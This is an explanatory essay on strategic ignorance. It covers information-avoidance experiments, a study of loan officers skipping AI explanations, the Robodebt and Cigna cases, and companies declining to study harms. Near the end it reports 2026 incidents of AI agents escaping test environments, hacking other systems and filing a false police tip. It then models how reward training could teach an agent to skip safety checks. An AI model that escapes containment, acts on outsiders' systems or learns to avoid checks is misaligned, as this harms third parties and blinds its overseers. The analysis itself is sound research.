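People in a position to punish may also prefer not to know. Balafoutas and colleagues cite experiments in which about a third of participants chose not to find out whether another player had been selfish, because punishing that player would have cost them something. These participants resemble overseers more closely than those in the original game do, because they avoided evidence about someone else's conduct and the duty to respond to it. Vu and Molho add that people who usually avoided seeing unfairness tended to punish it when they had to watch. That is a reason to send serious findings straight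 to the reviewer instead of storing them in a log the reviewer can choose not to open.

Publicity is a less reliable remedy. In some experiments, people give more when others can see them, but Vu and Molho describe a 20-country study in which publishing participants' decisions online barely changed their donations. In some but not all of the experiments that Grossman and Hua review, participants chose ignorance less often when an outsider might reveal the facts or punish them.

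Vu, the meta-analysis's lead author, suggests that appeals to conscience could even give people more reason to stay ignorant, because moralistic language threatens their self-image. Vu adds that researchers still need to test this systematically. A form that asks managers whether they have read the audit might work better than one that reminds them of their moral duty to patients.

### How far the results carry

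Most of these experiments involved very small sums. The partisans in Robbett and colleagues' study, for example, chose between $1.80 and $1.50 for themselves. A real launch could be worth far more to the manager and do far more harm to patients. Larger gains should make ignorance more tempting, but the prospect of serious harm might get more people to look. Experiments with such small stakes can't show which effect is stronger.

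Many participants were students or people who take online surveys for pay, often in Western countries. The 20-country study, with 7,978 participants, makes the Western bias less of a worry. In that study, altruistic choices were on average 20 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information, a slightly larger gap than in the meta-analysis. But few of these participants had professional training in checking things, and they had no duty to look during the game.

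Participants also play the original game only once, while a reviewer may face the same choice hundreds of times. Practice might help, since tho Pesch and colleagues' participants chose ignorance less often in later rounds. But they made only eight decisions over ten days, while a reviewer may approve requests all afternoon, and fatigue could lead the reviewer to check less.

The experiments also don't all test quite the same thing. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's moral wiggle room?* that researchers had never set out moral wiggle room as a precise theory, and that the meaning of its central concepts varies between studies. A pooled figure such as 40 percent therefore averages across different interpretations of those concepts as well as different people.

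Avoidance also happens outside the laboratory, at least in mild forms. Vu and Molho describe a field study of machines that refund the deposit on empty cans and bottles. When the machines also offered the option to donate the deposit to charity, fewer people recycled. People could have kept the money by pressing a button, but some apparently preferred not to be asked.

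## Whether human reviewers of AI avoid checking

Participants in the experiments described so far had no AI system to review. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with an AI system predicting who would default.

### Loan officers who skipped the reasons

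In Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), each participant considers two unemployed loan applicants, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. Participants can follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both. If the researchers draw a participant's response at random, that response alone determines what the lender does. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

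Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the others earned $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Most could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and a smaller group also chose whether to see the rating itself. Some read a hint that the explanation might involve race and gender, some read that it might involve finances, and some got no hint.

The more detailed explanations used SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. SHAP averages how much each fact changes the prediction over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose the predicted risk of default is 10 percent for a typical applicant, 16 percent with an employment gap, 14 percent with a low income and 24 percent with both. The gap adds 6 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it 8 points and assigns the low income the other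 6 of the 14-point increase. SHAP can assign points to race or gender in the same way, which would show a loan officer that the AI had counted them against an applicant.

*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 version of the paper, reports that roughly 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanations. People whose pay depended on repayment were more likely than the others to choose the scores and less likely to choose the explanations. Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the gap in avoiding explanations between these groups at 8.8 percentage points. The Harvard summary gives a gap of about 10 points for a version of the experiment that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

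Overload can't easily account for this, because both groups had the same two applicants to consider. But people paid on repayment might have skipped the explanation because the score was all they needed to earn the bonus. Chan tested this by replacing the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, and the gap between the two pay groups almost vanished. The gap also shrank when the explanation was presented as purely financial. If people paid on repayment had found explanations useless in general, they should have skipped these as well.

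That argument is good but incomplete. Participants on fixed pay may have opened explanations mainly to look for discrimination and lost interest when there was none to find, which would have closed the gap even if the other group looked no more often. The inspection rate in each group would show whether this happened, but the two summaries report only the difference.

The explanations did threaten the bonus. Altiorem reports that when an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6 percent) more likely to treat the two applicants equally, which implies a rise from about 18 to about 26 percent. Changed beliefs about the AI's accuracy didn't explain the increase, so the most likely reason is that participants thought the rating unfair. Still, roughly three-quarters of those who saw such an explanation apparently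 followed the AI.

Judging by the figures, around half of the people on fixed pay also skipped the explanation, so the bonus accounts for only about one in six or seven refusals among those whose pay depended on repayment. Some of the others may have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable choice about fairness, which people can dread even on fixed pay, and some probably weren't interested.

As in most of the earlier experiments, participants made a one-off decision for very little money, so a bank's loan officers might behave differently.

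### What onlookers punished

Chan also measured how people treat someone who chose not to know. Participants could pay one cent for each dollar they removed from another participant's bonus, up to $10. They considered three versions of a decision-maker who had followed the AI for selfish reasons: one who knew that it took race into account, one who didn't know, and one who could have found out but chose not to.

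Altiorem reports that participants imposed penalties equal to 13.3 percent of earnings on people whose pay depended on repayment and who accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. It is unclear from the summary whether the comparison is with people who knew or with people who had no chance to know.

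The hospital manager's best choice depends on which reading is right. If onlookers punished chosen ignorance more than knowledge, leaving the audit unread would not protect the manager from them. If they punished it more than innocent ignorance but not more than knowledge, the manager might still do better by not looking. Either way, Chan's participants knew that the decision-maker had declined to look, which colleagues in an office often can't tell.

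### Undervaluing an explanation

People can also turn down useful information even when they have nothing to hide. In a second experiment, which Chan registered separately as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labeled the borrower high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation giving the main reason for the label. The bidding procedure gave them an incentive to bid exactly what they thought the explanation was worth.

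The borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants bid once, received a free note saying that the borrower had spent those years in an accredited training program, and then bid again. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant someone had been fired. If the explanation named the gap as the main reason, the note would show that the AI had probably misjudged the borrower. If it named something else, the note would matter much less. The note therefore made the explanation more useful, so bids should have risen.

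Bids fell by 25.6 percent, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. They rose only among participants whom Chan had guided through the reasoning, by 23.7 percent. The note always came before the second bid, so boredom or second thoughts about spending money could explain some of the fall. But the guided participants bid in the same order, and their bids rose.

Moral discomfort can't explain the result, because the task involved no conflict between fairness and profit. Participants missed the connection between the two pieces of information. The same could happen to a nurse who knows that a patient's alarming blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff. The nurse may think they already know the important fact and skip the page that gives the AI's reasons, but only that page would show whether the AI had relied on the reading.

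### Finding out why reviewers skip a check

A manager can adapt Chan's design to find out why staff don't check. Suppose the hospital's nurses approve the AI's urgency rankings and can open a page of reasons before each approval, but open it only 40 percent of the time. The hospital could try the following changes one at a time, each on randomly chosen shifts.

A study could start by changing what nurses have to do after finding a fault, while keeping the number of cases and the time for each the same. On some shifts, the nurse who finds a fault would have to write it up and manage the delay, while on others a colleague would take over. If nurses open the page more often when a colleague takes over, the consequences of finding a fault had been discouraging them from looking.

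Another change would make checking almost effortless by reducing the page to one line behind one click and giving reviewers paid time to read it. If checking then rose sharply, that would suggest effort or overload had been keeping reviewers from looking. But earlier experiments found that easy access also weakens the excuse for not looking, so some of the rise may come from people who had been using that excuse.

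On some shifts, the hospital could also limit the page to facts that could never oblige a nurse to stop or report anything. If nurses open this version more often than the full one, they were probably avoiding what the full one might show. The manager should compare the actual inspection rates as well as the gap between groups, for the same reason that Chan's result is hard to interpret. Finally, the hospital could test for the mistake in the second experiment by giving nurses a short lesson on how the AI's reasons combine with what they already know.

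| Change | If checking recovers | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the personal cost of finding a fault | Nurses were avoiding the consequences of knowing | Overload, lack of interest or self-image is more likely |
| Make the check nearly free | Effort or overload was the main obstacle, though some nurses may have lost an excuse | Nurses would rather not know, or see no use in checking |
| Remove the troublesome content | Nurses were avoiding what they might find | They are skipping checks in general |
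| Teach nurses how to use the reasons | They had undervalued the information | They already knew its value, or have another reason to skip it |

More than one obstacle may keep nurses from inspecting. Suppose the inspection rate rises from 40 to 60 percent when the check is easy, to 55 percent when a colleague handles the faults, and to 90 percent with both changes. The separate gains of 20 and 15 points total 35, but the two changes together add 50. The other 15 points would come from nurses whom either obstacle alone was enough to stop. A manager who tried only one change would see no effect on these nurses and wrongly conclude that the obstacle it removed didn't matter to them.

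For these tests, the hospital would need roughly 500 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a nine-percentage-point difference when nurses make about half of the checks. It would need more if the same few nurses made most of the decisions. Someone else should review the cases during the test, since removing content from a safety check could endanger patients.

Nobody can rerun a past decision this way, but records may allow similar comparisons. An investigator can ask how much work the skipped check required, whether the person did other checks that took as much work but would not have left them with an unwelcome duty, and whether anyone told them not to look.

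### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, patients sued the US health insurer Cigna over software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the suit alleges that hundreds of thousands of claims were denied this way and that California law required Cigna to examine each one individually. The court filings describe PxDx as an algorithm or a process rather than AI, but a doctor who approves its output must decide whether to check it, just as a reviewer of AI must.

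Cigna argued that some of the legal claims were filed too late and that three of the named plaintiffs had no standing to allege that PxDx had denied their treatment. It submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, Julie Kessel. Judge Dale Drozd accepted these arguments in part but let the case continue. The arguments limit who can sue and over what, but don't address how carefully the doctors reviewed insurance claims.

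In August 2026, both sides submitted a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The remaining plaintiffs were Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court on October 29, 2026, for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna file its opposition the following January. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

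The filings establish neither strategic ignorance nor overload. A doctor with an enormous queue might approve denials in bulk to get through it. A doctor might also prefer not to open a file that could show the treatment was justified, because overturning the denial would take more work or count against a target. Cigna may also never have expected its doctors to open the files, in which case whoever designed the process made the important choice.

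The documents could help distinguish these explanations. If doctors opened files when PxDx recommended payment but not when it recommended denial, workload alone would be a poor explanation. Evidence that they had plenty of time would also count against overload. Pay records would show whether they gained anything by denying claims, and instructions or training materials would show whether they had a real choice.

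### Robodebt and the advice nobody finished

There is much more evidence about Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments. It shows overload, signs of strategic ignorance, and outright concealment. The Department of Human Services used a simple automated calculation that spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

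Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The calculation would assign them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The department could demand repayment unless they could show the inference was wrong.

In 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. Ministers approved the scheme the following March. Apart from a pause in 2017, it continued until September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct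 and four had not.

The two adverse findings concern people who hid what they knew. The agency found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme wouldn't involve averaging. It found that Serena Wilson of Social Services misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017 by leaving the 2014 advice out of a reply and misrepresenting why the department had changed its position. The Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme met legal requirements, but it wasn't avoiding a check, since it had asked for legal advice and hadn't received all of it.

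Withnell and Wilson could each answer part of the case against them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that colleagues might have persuaded Withnell, before ministers considered the proposal, that no change in the law was needed. Wilson testified that she had believed the scheme didn't involve averaging. She also conceded that she had probably omitted the advice, but prosecutors couldn't have used that testimony in a criminal trial. The commission referred neither of them for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

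The case of Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, is the clearest test of overload. In February 2015 he signed a document stating that the proposal would need a change in the law. The version that went to ministers in March indicated that no change was needed, and he didn't ask why. The royal commission raised the possibility that he had "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry", which would be strategic ignorance.

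The anti-corruption agency rejected that. The proposal was one of 51 in the social services budget submission, and ministers met for four to six hours at a time over about six to eight weeks. They relied on short summaries from the finance department and on assurances from senior officials that the legal questions had been resolved. Departments often changed their views while developing a policy, so the agency accepted Morrison's evidence that he hadn't thought the two documents were inconsistent.

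The agency added that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood how the scheme complied with the law, so asking would have achieved nothing. It also thought that an experienced minister who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because the deception was likely to come out and damage the government. In the manager's calculation, this means that the chance of someone tracing the harm to him was high. This reasoning assumes a sensible politician, and people do misjudge such risks, but the agency found no evidence that came close to showing that Morrison deliberately refused to ask. In a *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed the report and said that it cleared him of misleading ministers.

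Two other findings by the royal commission would be clear examples of strategic ignorance if they were established. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who led Human Services, told staff in January 2017 to stop responding to a request for legal advice so that the Ombudsman wouldn't learn the scheme was unlawful. It also found that Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, held back advice that year because she expected executives not to want it. These findings can't be treated as established because the anti-corruption agency, which heard from both women and 37 other witnesses in private, concluded that neither had engaged in corrupt conduct.

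The best evidence of avoidance concerns a draft of legal advice that Social Services sought in 2018 from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports testimony that the draft was potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme, and that nobody discussed it further or took steps to finalize it. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticizing a wider practice of leaving advice in draft and failing to ensure that senior officials saw it. The secretary of Social Services said she didn't learn of the Clayton Utz advice until November 2019.

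Overload is a weak explanation here, because the department had already commissioned the advice and received a draft, so most of the work was done. A final version would also have been much harder to ignore. Habit is a more serious alternative. If the department's lawyers left welcome advice in draft as often as unwelcome advice, this draft may have received no special treatment. An investigator could compare how often each kind was finalized. With only the files to work from, that would be the closest equivalent to repeating a check with the troublesome content removed.

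## Whether companies avoid studying their own AI systems

Robodebt's legal advice could remain a draft without anyone saying that the department preferred not to know. To learn something, a large organization relies on different people to propose a study, approve it, collect the data, write up the results and pass them to whoever can act.

Suppose a nurse at the hospital suspects that the AI system ranks elderly patients too low, and an analyst proposes a study. A lawyer worried about privacy asks the analyst to leave out patients' ages. The analyst studies the remaining data and reports "opportunities to improve consistency", because the hospital discourages alarming language. A department head who gets forty reports a month sends the manager a one-line summary. The manager never learns about the elderly patients, though nobody meant to hide anything. If each of four people had an 80 percent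 chance of passing on an unwelcome finding intact, it would reach the manager 41 percent of the time.

An executive who would rather not know about an AI system's harms may only need to give lawyers a veto over sensitive research. A lawyer may be blamed for approving a study that later turns up in court, but is less likely to be blamed for blocking one, because people rarely trace an injury to a study that was never done.

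Companies have legitimate reasons to turn studies down, including privacy, cost and poor design, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a company is avoiding what a study might find. Repeated refusals of studies of possible harm would be stronger evidence if the company also approved equally costly and intrusive studies of what keeps customers coming back.

### Why a written finding can be expensive

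In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that discovery gives companies in safety-critical fields a perverse incentive not to document dangers unless the law requires it. They quote published legal advice warning that an engineer's well-meant email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw could later implicate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California decision about a Ford Pinto fire, as a case that Ford lost after discussing a risk in documents its opponents could obtain.

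Knowledge matters in these cases because product liability depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it, as *Behind the Curtain* explains (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Punitive damages depend on whether the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. In the manager's calculation, a written finding can expose a company to the larger sanction, K, instead of the smaller one, N.

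The hospital manager could avoid both sanctions by stopping the launch, but a company whose product is already on sale can't undo any harm it has done, and a study may help injured customers prove that harm. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its product has hurt people, and that their claims would cost $100 million if they succeeded. Without an internal study, the customers would have a 10 percent chance of proving their case; with one, they would have a 40 percent chance. Commissioning the study then adds 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1) × $100 million, or $6 million, to the company's expected costs. These figures are invented, and they leave out that a reassuring study could help the company's defense and an alarming one could prevent further injuries. But the savings from preventing injuries can offset less of the added cost when more of the harm has already happened.

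The legal advice is about not writing problems down, which is different from not finding them. Two people in a small firm can discuss a danger and fix it without a written record. But in a large company, a finding that nobody may write down is unlikely to reach the people who could act on it, and it may be lost when the researcher who made it leaves. Casper and colleagues show that the incentive exists and that lawyers know about it, but they don't measure how many companies act on it.

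The same problem arises after something has gone wrong. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that a proper investigation of an AI agent's failure would reconstruct what the agent received, which tools it used and what it decided, then examine whether the company had ignored warnings from tests before launch. The findings could prevent another accident, but they are also what an injured customer's lawyer needs to prove negligence. Trout and colleagues report that companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability, and that companies bury forensic findings as a result. Their evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks, and their view that AI will be no different is a prediction.

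A company can also route findings through its lawyers, because attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic* describes a copyright case in which a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over communications about why it had deleted two datasets of books. In February 2026, another judge set that order aside. The case illustrates how hard it can be for outsiders to learn why a company deleted data, though it is unrelated to safety research.

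### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

The best-documented recent allegation of this kind in the technology industry concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and sells virtual-reality headsets. Six current and former employees accused Meta's legal team of trying to "establish plausible deniability" about the headsets' effects on young users, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Two of the six, former researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) reports that Sattizahn had worked at Meta for six years before leaving in 2024.

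In written answers to senators, published as *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn says lawyers refused entire studies because the knowledge would be "risky" for Meta to have. He says they also had researchers redesign studies to collect less incriminating data, ruled out some kinds of analysis, edited results, and limited who inside the company could see them. AFP reports that Meta advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal".

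Sattizahn says that after a study linked virtual reality to emotional and psychological harm, a lawyer demanded that the team remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. The demand is hard to explain by cost, because deleting survey questions saves almost nothing. When Sattizahn objected, the lawyer reportedly replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

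Children's ages were another sensitive subject. US privacy law gives a general-audience service extra duties once it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13, so a company can postpone those duties by not finding out. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) described the company's conduct as "willful blindness" and wrote that its legal staff had reportedly rejected research partly to avoid actual knowledge of children using the platform. An employee had already estimated in 2017 that up to 80 or 90 percent of the people in some virtual rooms were underage. Sattizahn believes that Meta didn't invest in better data on age because it would then have had to remove many accounts.

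Meta spokesperson Dani Lever told the Washington Post that the allegations were a "predetermined and false narrative" built on cherry-picked examples. Meta disputed that lawyers could approve or reject research and said they never edited results. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that in the disputed case the researchers had interviewed a consenting mother and recorded nothing that could identify her child.

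The whistleblowers supported their claims with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, which are much stronger evidence than rumor. But they chose which documents to hand over, and those may not be typical. Meta's figure of 180 studies doesn't refute Sattizahn's complaint, which is about what researchers could ask and report. The senators requested every proposal involving minors that went through Meta's special review for sensitive topics, with the reasons for each rejection or change. A complete list would be far better evidence than either side's examples.

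Courts have also examined documents about Meta's research on teenagers who use its social media platforms. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, describes messages in which researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that privilege didn't protect the messages because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had followed advice meant to obscure its liability. She said she wasn't deciding whether it had. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The city's appeals court left the order in place in July 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had backed Meta's appeal, the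 court found no "clear and indisputable error", a hard standard to meet.

A federal magistrate judge in California read the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the judge found no destruction of evidence. Meta hadn't adopted the wording changes discussed in two of the documents, and it had kept the earlier versions of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted to change. The judge ordered Meta to produce those versions.

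However, destroying evidence is different from avoiding knowledge. One of the four documents concerned talks with lawyers about redesigning a study. Redesigning a study before it collects any data destroys no evidence, even if the only purpose is to avoid learning something. The old drafts can show what researchers planned to ask, but not what participants would have answered.

In August 2026, the federal judge in a trial of four states' claims against Meta declined to bar Sattizahn's testimony altogether. She regarded lawyers' comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege doesn't cover, but doubted that work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Five days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general.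 The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

The privacy group EPIC says that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, obtained through discovery. A company lawyer could easily conclude that it is safer not to do such research. But messages about limiting the research also ended up in court, so restricting a study for legal reasons may create a different kind of damaging evidence. A company might instead do the research and keep it private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta data analyst defended secrecy by saying that outsiders would misinterpret the findings.

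This evidence concerns how a technology company handled research on its users, not research on AI models. The senators did ask Meta for its research on children's use of its generative AI, but they did not specifically allege that lawyers had blocked it. Casper and colleagues' closest example from AI is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. It may have investigated thoroughly in private, so the episode is better evidence of secrecy than of ignorance.

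### Employers who decide whether to check

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online, and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does that. Under the city's rules, a tool can fall outside the law if its score is one of several factors and counts for no more than the others.

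In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, just under 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded, in good faith or because it suited them, that theirs weren't covered. Employers don't have to announce that conclusion, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

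An employer has reason to prefer the exemption. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Posting that figure could invite a lawsuit, while the fine for not posting an audit is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though violations can accumulate daily. Nearly all of the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most tools pass, or perhaps employers that expected or received bad results didn't post an audit. Employers that received bad results had already checked their tools, so even a deliberate failure to post an audit isn't always strategic ignorance.

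A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that the city wasn't looking very hard for violations either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, a weak method here because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved. The gap between the two counts could as easily reflect a lack of expertise or staff as a wish not to find violations.

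### The case that knowing pays

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that careful documentation lowers a responsible AI developer's liability. If so, testing products thoroughly and recording the findings can serve a company's own interests.

Kierans and colleagues base part of their argument on how US courts judge negligence. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though many tugboats sailed without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. From this case, they infer that a court could hold AI developers to a sensible published standard, such as the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, even if few of them follow it. A developer with no record of testing would then have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

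They also draw on nuclear power, citing Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. As a warning, they cite a study that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

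The comparison with nuclear operators is limited because they work under licences and face inspectors, so they can't choose to keep no safety records. An AI developer that can make that choice faces different incentives. Ignorance can eventually be disastrous for a company, as it was at Fukushima, but the people who overlook a problem may benefit for years and retire before anything happens.

Kierans et al. and Casper et al. largely describe different documents. A record that a company found and fixed a fault is useful to it in court, while a record that it found a fault and launched anyway is a legal risk. Researchers proposing a study usually can't promise which kind of record it will produce, because someone else decides whether to pay for the repair. Companies that expect to fix what they find therefore have much more reason to look. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press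 AI developers to be less candid, but they also report the view that developers might escape the worst liability by pointing to their frequent warnings and their efforts to prevent harm.

### What followed the disclosures of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and both companies came under investigation. The order of events makes it hard to establish that the disclosures led to the investigations.

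OpenAI's incident, a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face, came to light first. Axios published highlights of an investigation into it on August 29. On October 9, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

By then, the US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed its subpoenas in mid-October but had begun the probe in the summer. Anthropic's October report therefore can't have started the probe. OpenAI's incident might have, but "the summer" is too vague to tell. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic's report might have contributed to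 that, although people at other AI companies received similar demands.

The link is closer in Europe, where the inquiries concern the kind of incident that the companies had disclosed. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

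Even so, nobody has shown that the companies would have escaped scrutiny by keeping quiet. The agents had acted on other people's systems, and those people could have noticed and complained. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and other coverage. Checking sooner would therefore have spared Anthropic some criticism.

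No one has shown that the inquiries made either company look less carefully afterward. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but also prevents those tests from revealing how its models behave on real websites. The company announced this in the same report as the incidents, before the FTC confirmed its subpoenas, and preventing further harm is reason enough for the suspension. Former Meta researchers do allege that exposure led the company to investigate less. They say its lawyers tightened their control of research after an employee leaked internal documents in 2021. The allegation took about four years to reach Congress. If an AI company were doing something similar, the first signs would probably be internal, in tests that its researchers proposed and its lawyers rejected.

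## Whether AI agents learn to avoid checking

Managers and lawyers who avoid finding something out do so because they expect it to cause trouble. An AI agent trained by reward could learn to skip checks without any such expectation, because skipping them raised its score, as it did for the hospital agent that left the allergy page closed.

### How reward could teach an agent not to look

Suppose developers put an agent in the hospital manager's place and score it by the manager's payoffs, so that checking earns 75 points on average and skipping earns 90. The simplest agent to analyze has one adjustable number, x, in place of a real model's many weights. It checks with probability t, where:

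t = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This formula, called a sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. At x = 0 the agent checks half the time, and lower values of x make it check less. Its average score is 75t + 90(1 − t), or 90 − 15t. The training software repeatedly nudges x in whichever direction raises that average, by an amount proportional to the gradient, which is how steeply the average changes with x:

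−15t(1 − t)

The gradient is negative whenever t is between 0 and 1, so every update makes the agent check less. If the checking rate starts at 50 percent and the software moves x by a tenth of the gradient each time, the rate falls to 17 percent after five updates and 8 percent after ten. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts, so the rate would fluctuate as it fell.

Nothing in this calculation represents a motive. The decline would occur even if checking took no effort, because the gradient would still be negative, at −10t(1 − t).

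The factor t(1 − t) makes the push strongest when the agent checks about half the time. When the agent checks 99 percent of the time, the push is only about a twenty-fifth as strong, because the software has few high-scoring skips to reinforce. A model that checks very reliably when training begins might therefore keep doing so for a long time. The push is equally weak when the agent checks 1 percent of the time, so a habit of checking would return slowly after training had removed it, even if the developers corrected the scores.

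Developers could make matters worse by penalizing only knowing violations. They might be tempted to because a transcript in which an agent finds an allergy conflict and carries on looks terrible, while one in which it never opened the page looks like an honest mistake. In the manager example, this is equivalent to setting N, the sanction for unknowing harm, to zero. Skipping the check then earns 100 points, and its advantage over checking grows from 15 points to 25.

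That assumes the agent always stops when it finds a problem, which it may not do early in training. Suppose it goes ahead half the time and loses an average of 500 points for each knowing violation, as the manager does when K is 1,000. Checking then earns only 35 points on average, and the gradient is −65t(1 − t). The agent can avoid the penalty by learning to stop when it finds a problem or by learning not to check, and training pushes it toward both at once. If checking becomes rare first, the agent gets little practice at stopping. A heavier penalty for knowing violations could reduce checking while an agent is still learning, even though raising K above 200 changed nothing for a manager who always makes the best choice.

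All of this is a prediction. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on rewards like these and then measured how often it checked. Developers also train models on many tasks, and checking raises the reward in some of them. A programming agent that runs the tests before submitting its code, for example, will usually score higher than one that doesn't. The arithmetic shows only that training favors skipping a check when checking can lose the agent its reward and skipping usually can't.

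### What current models do when they can look

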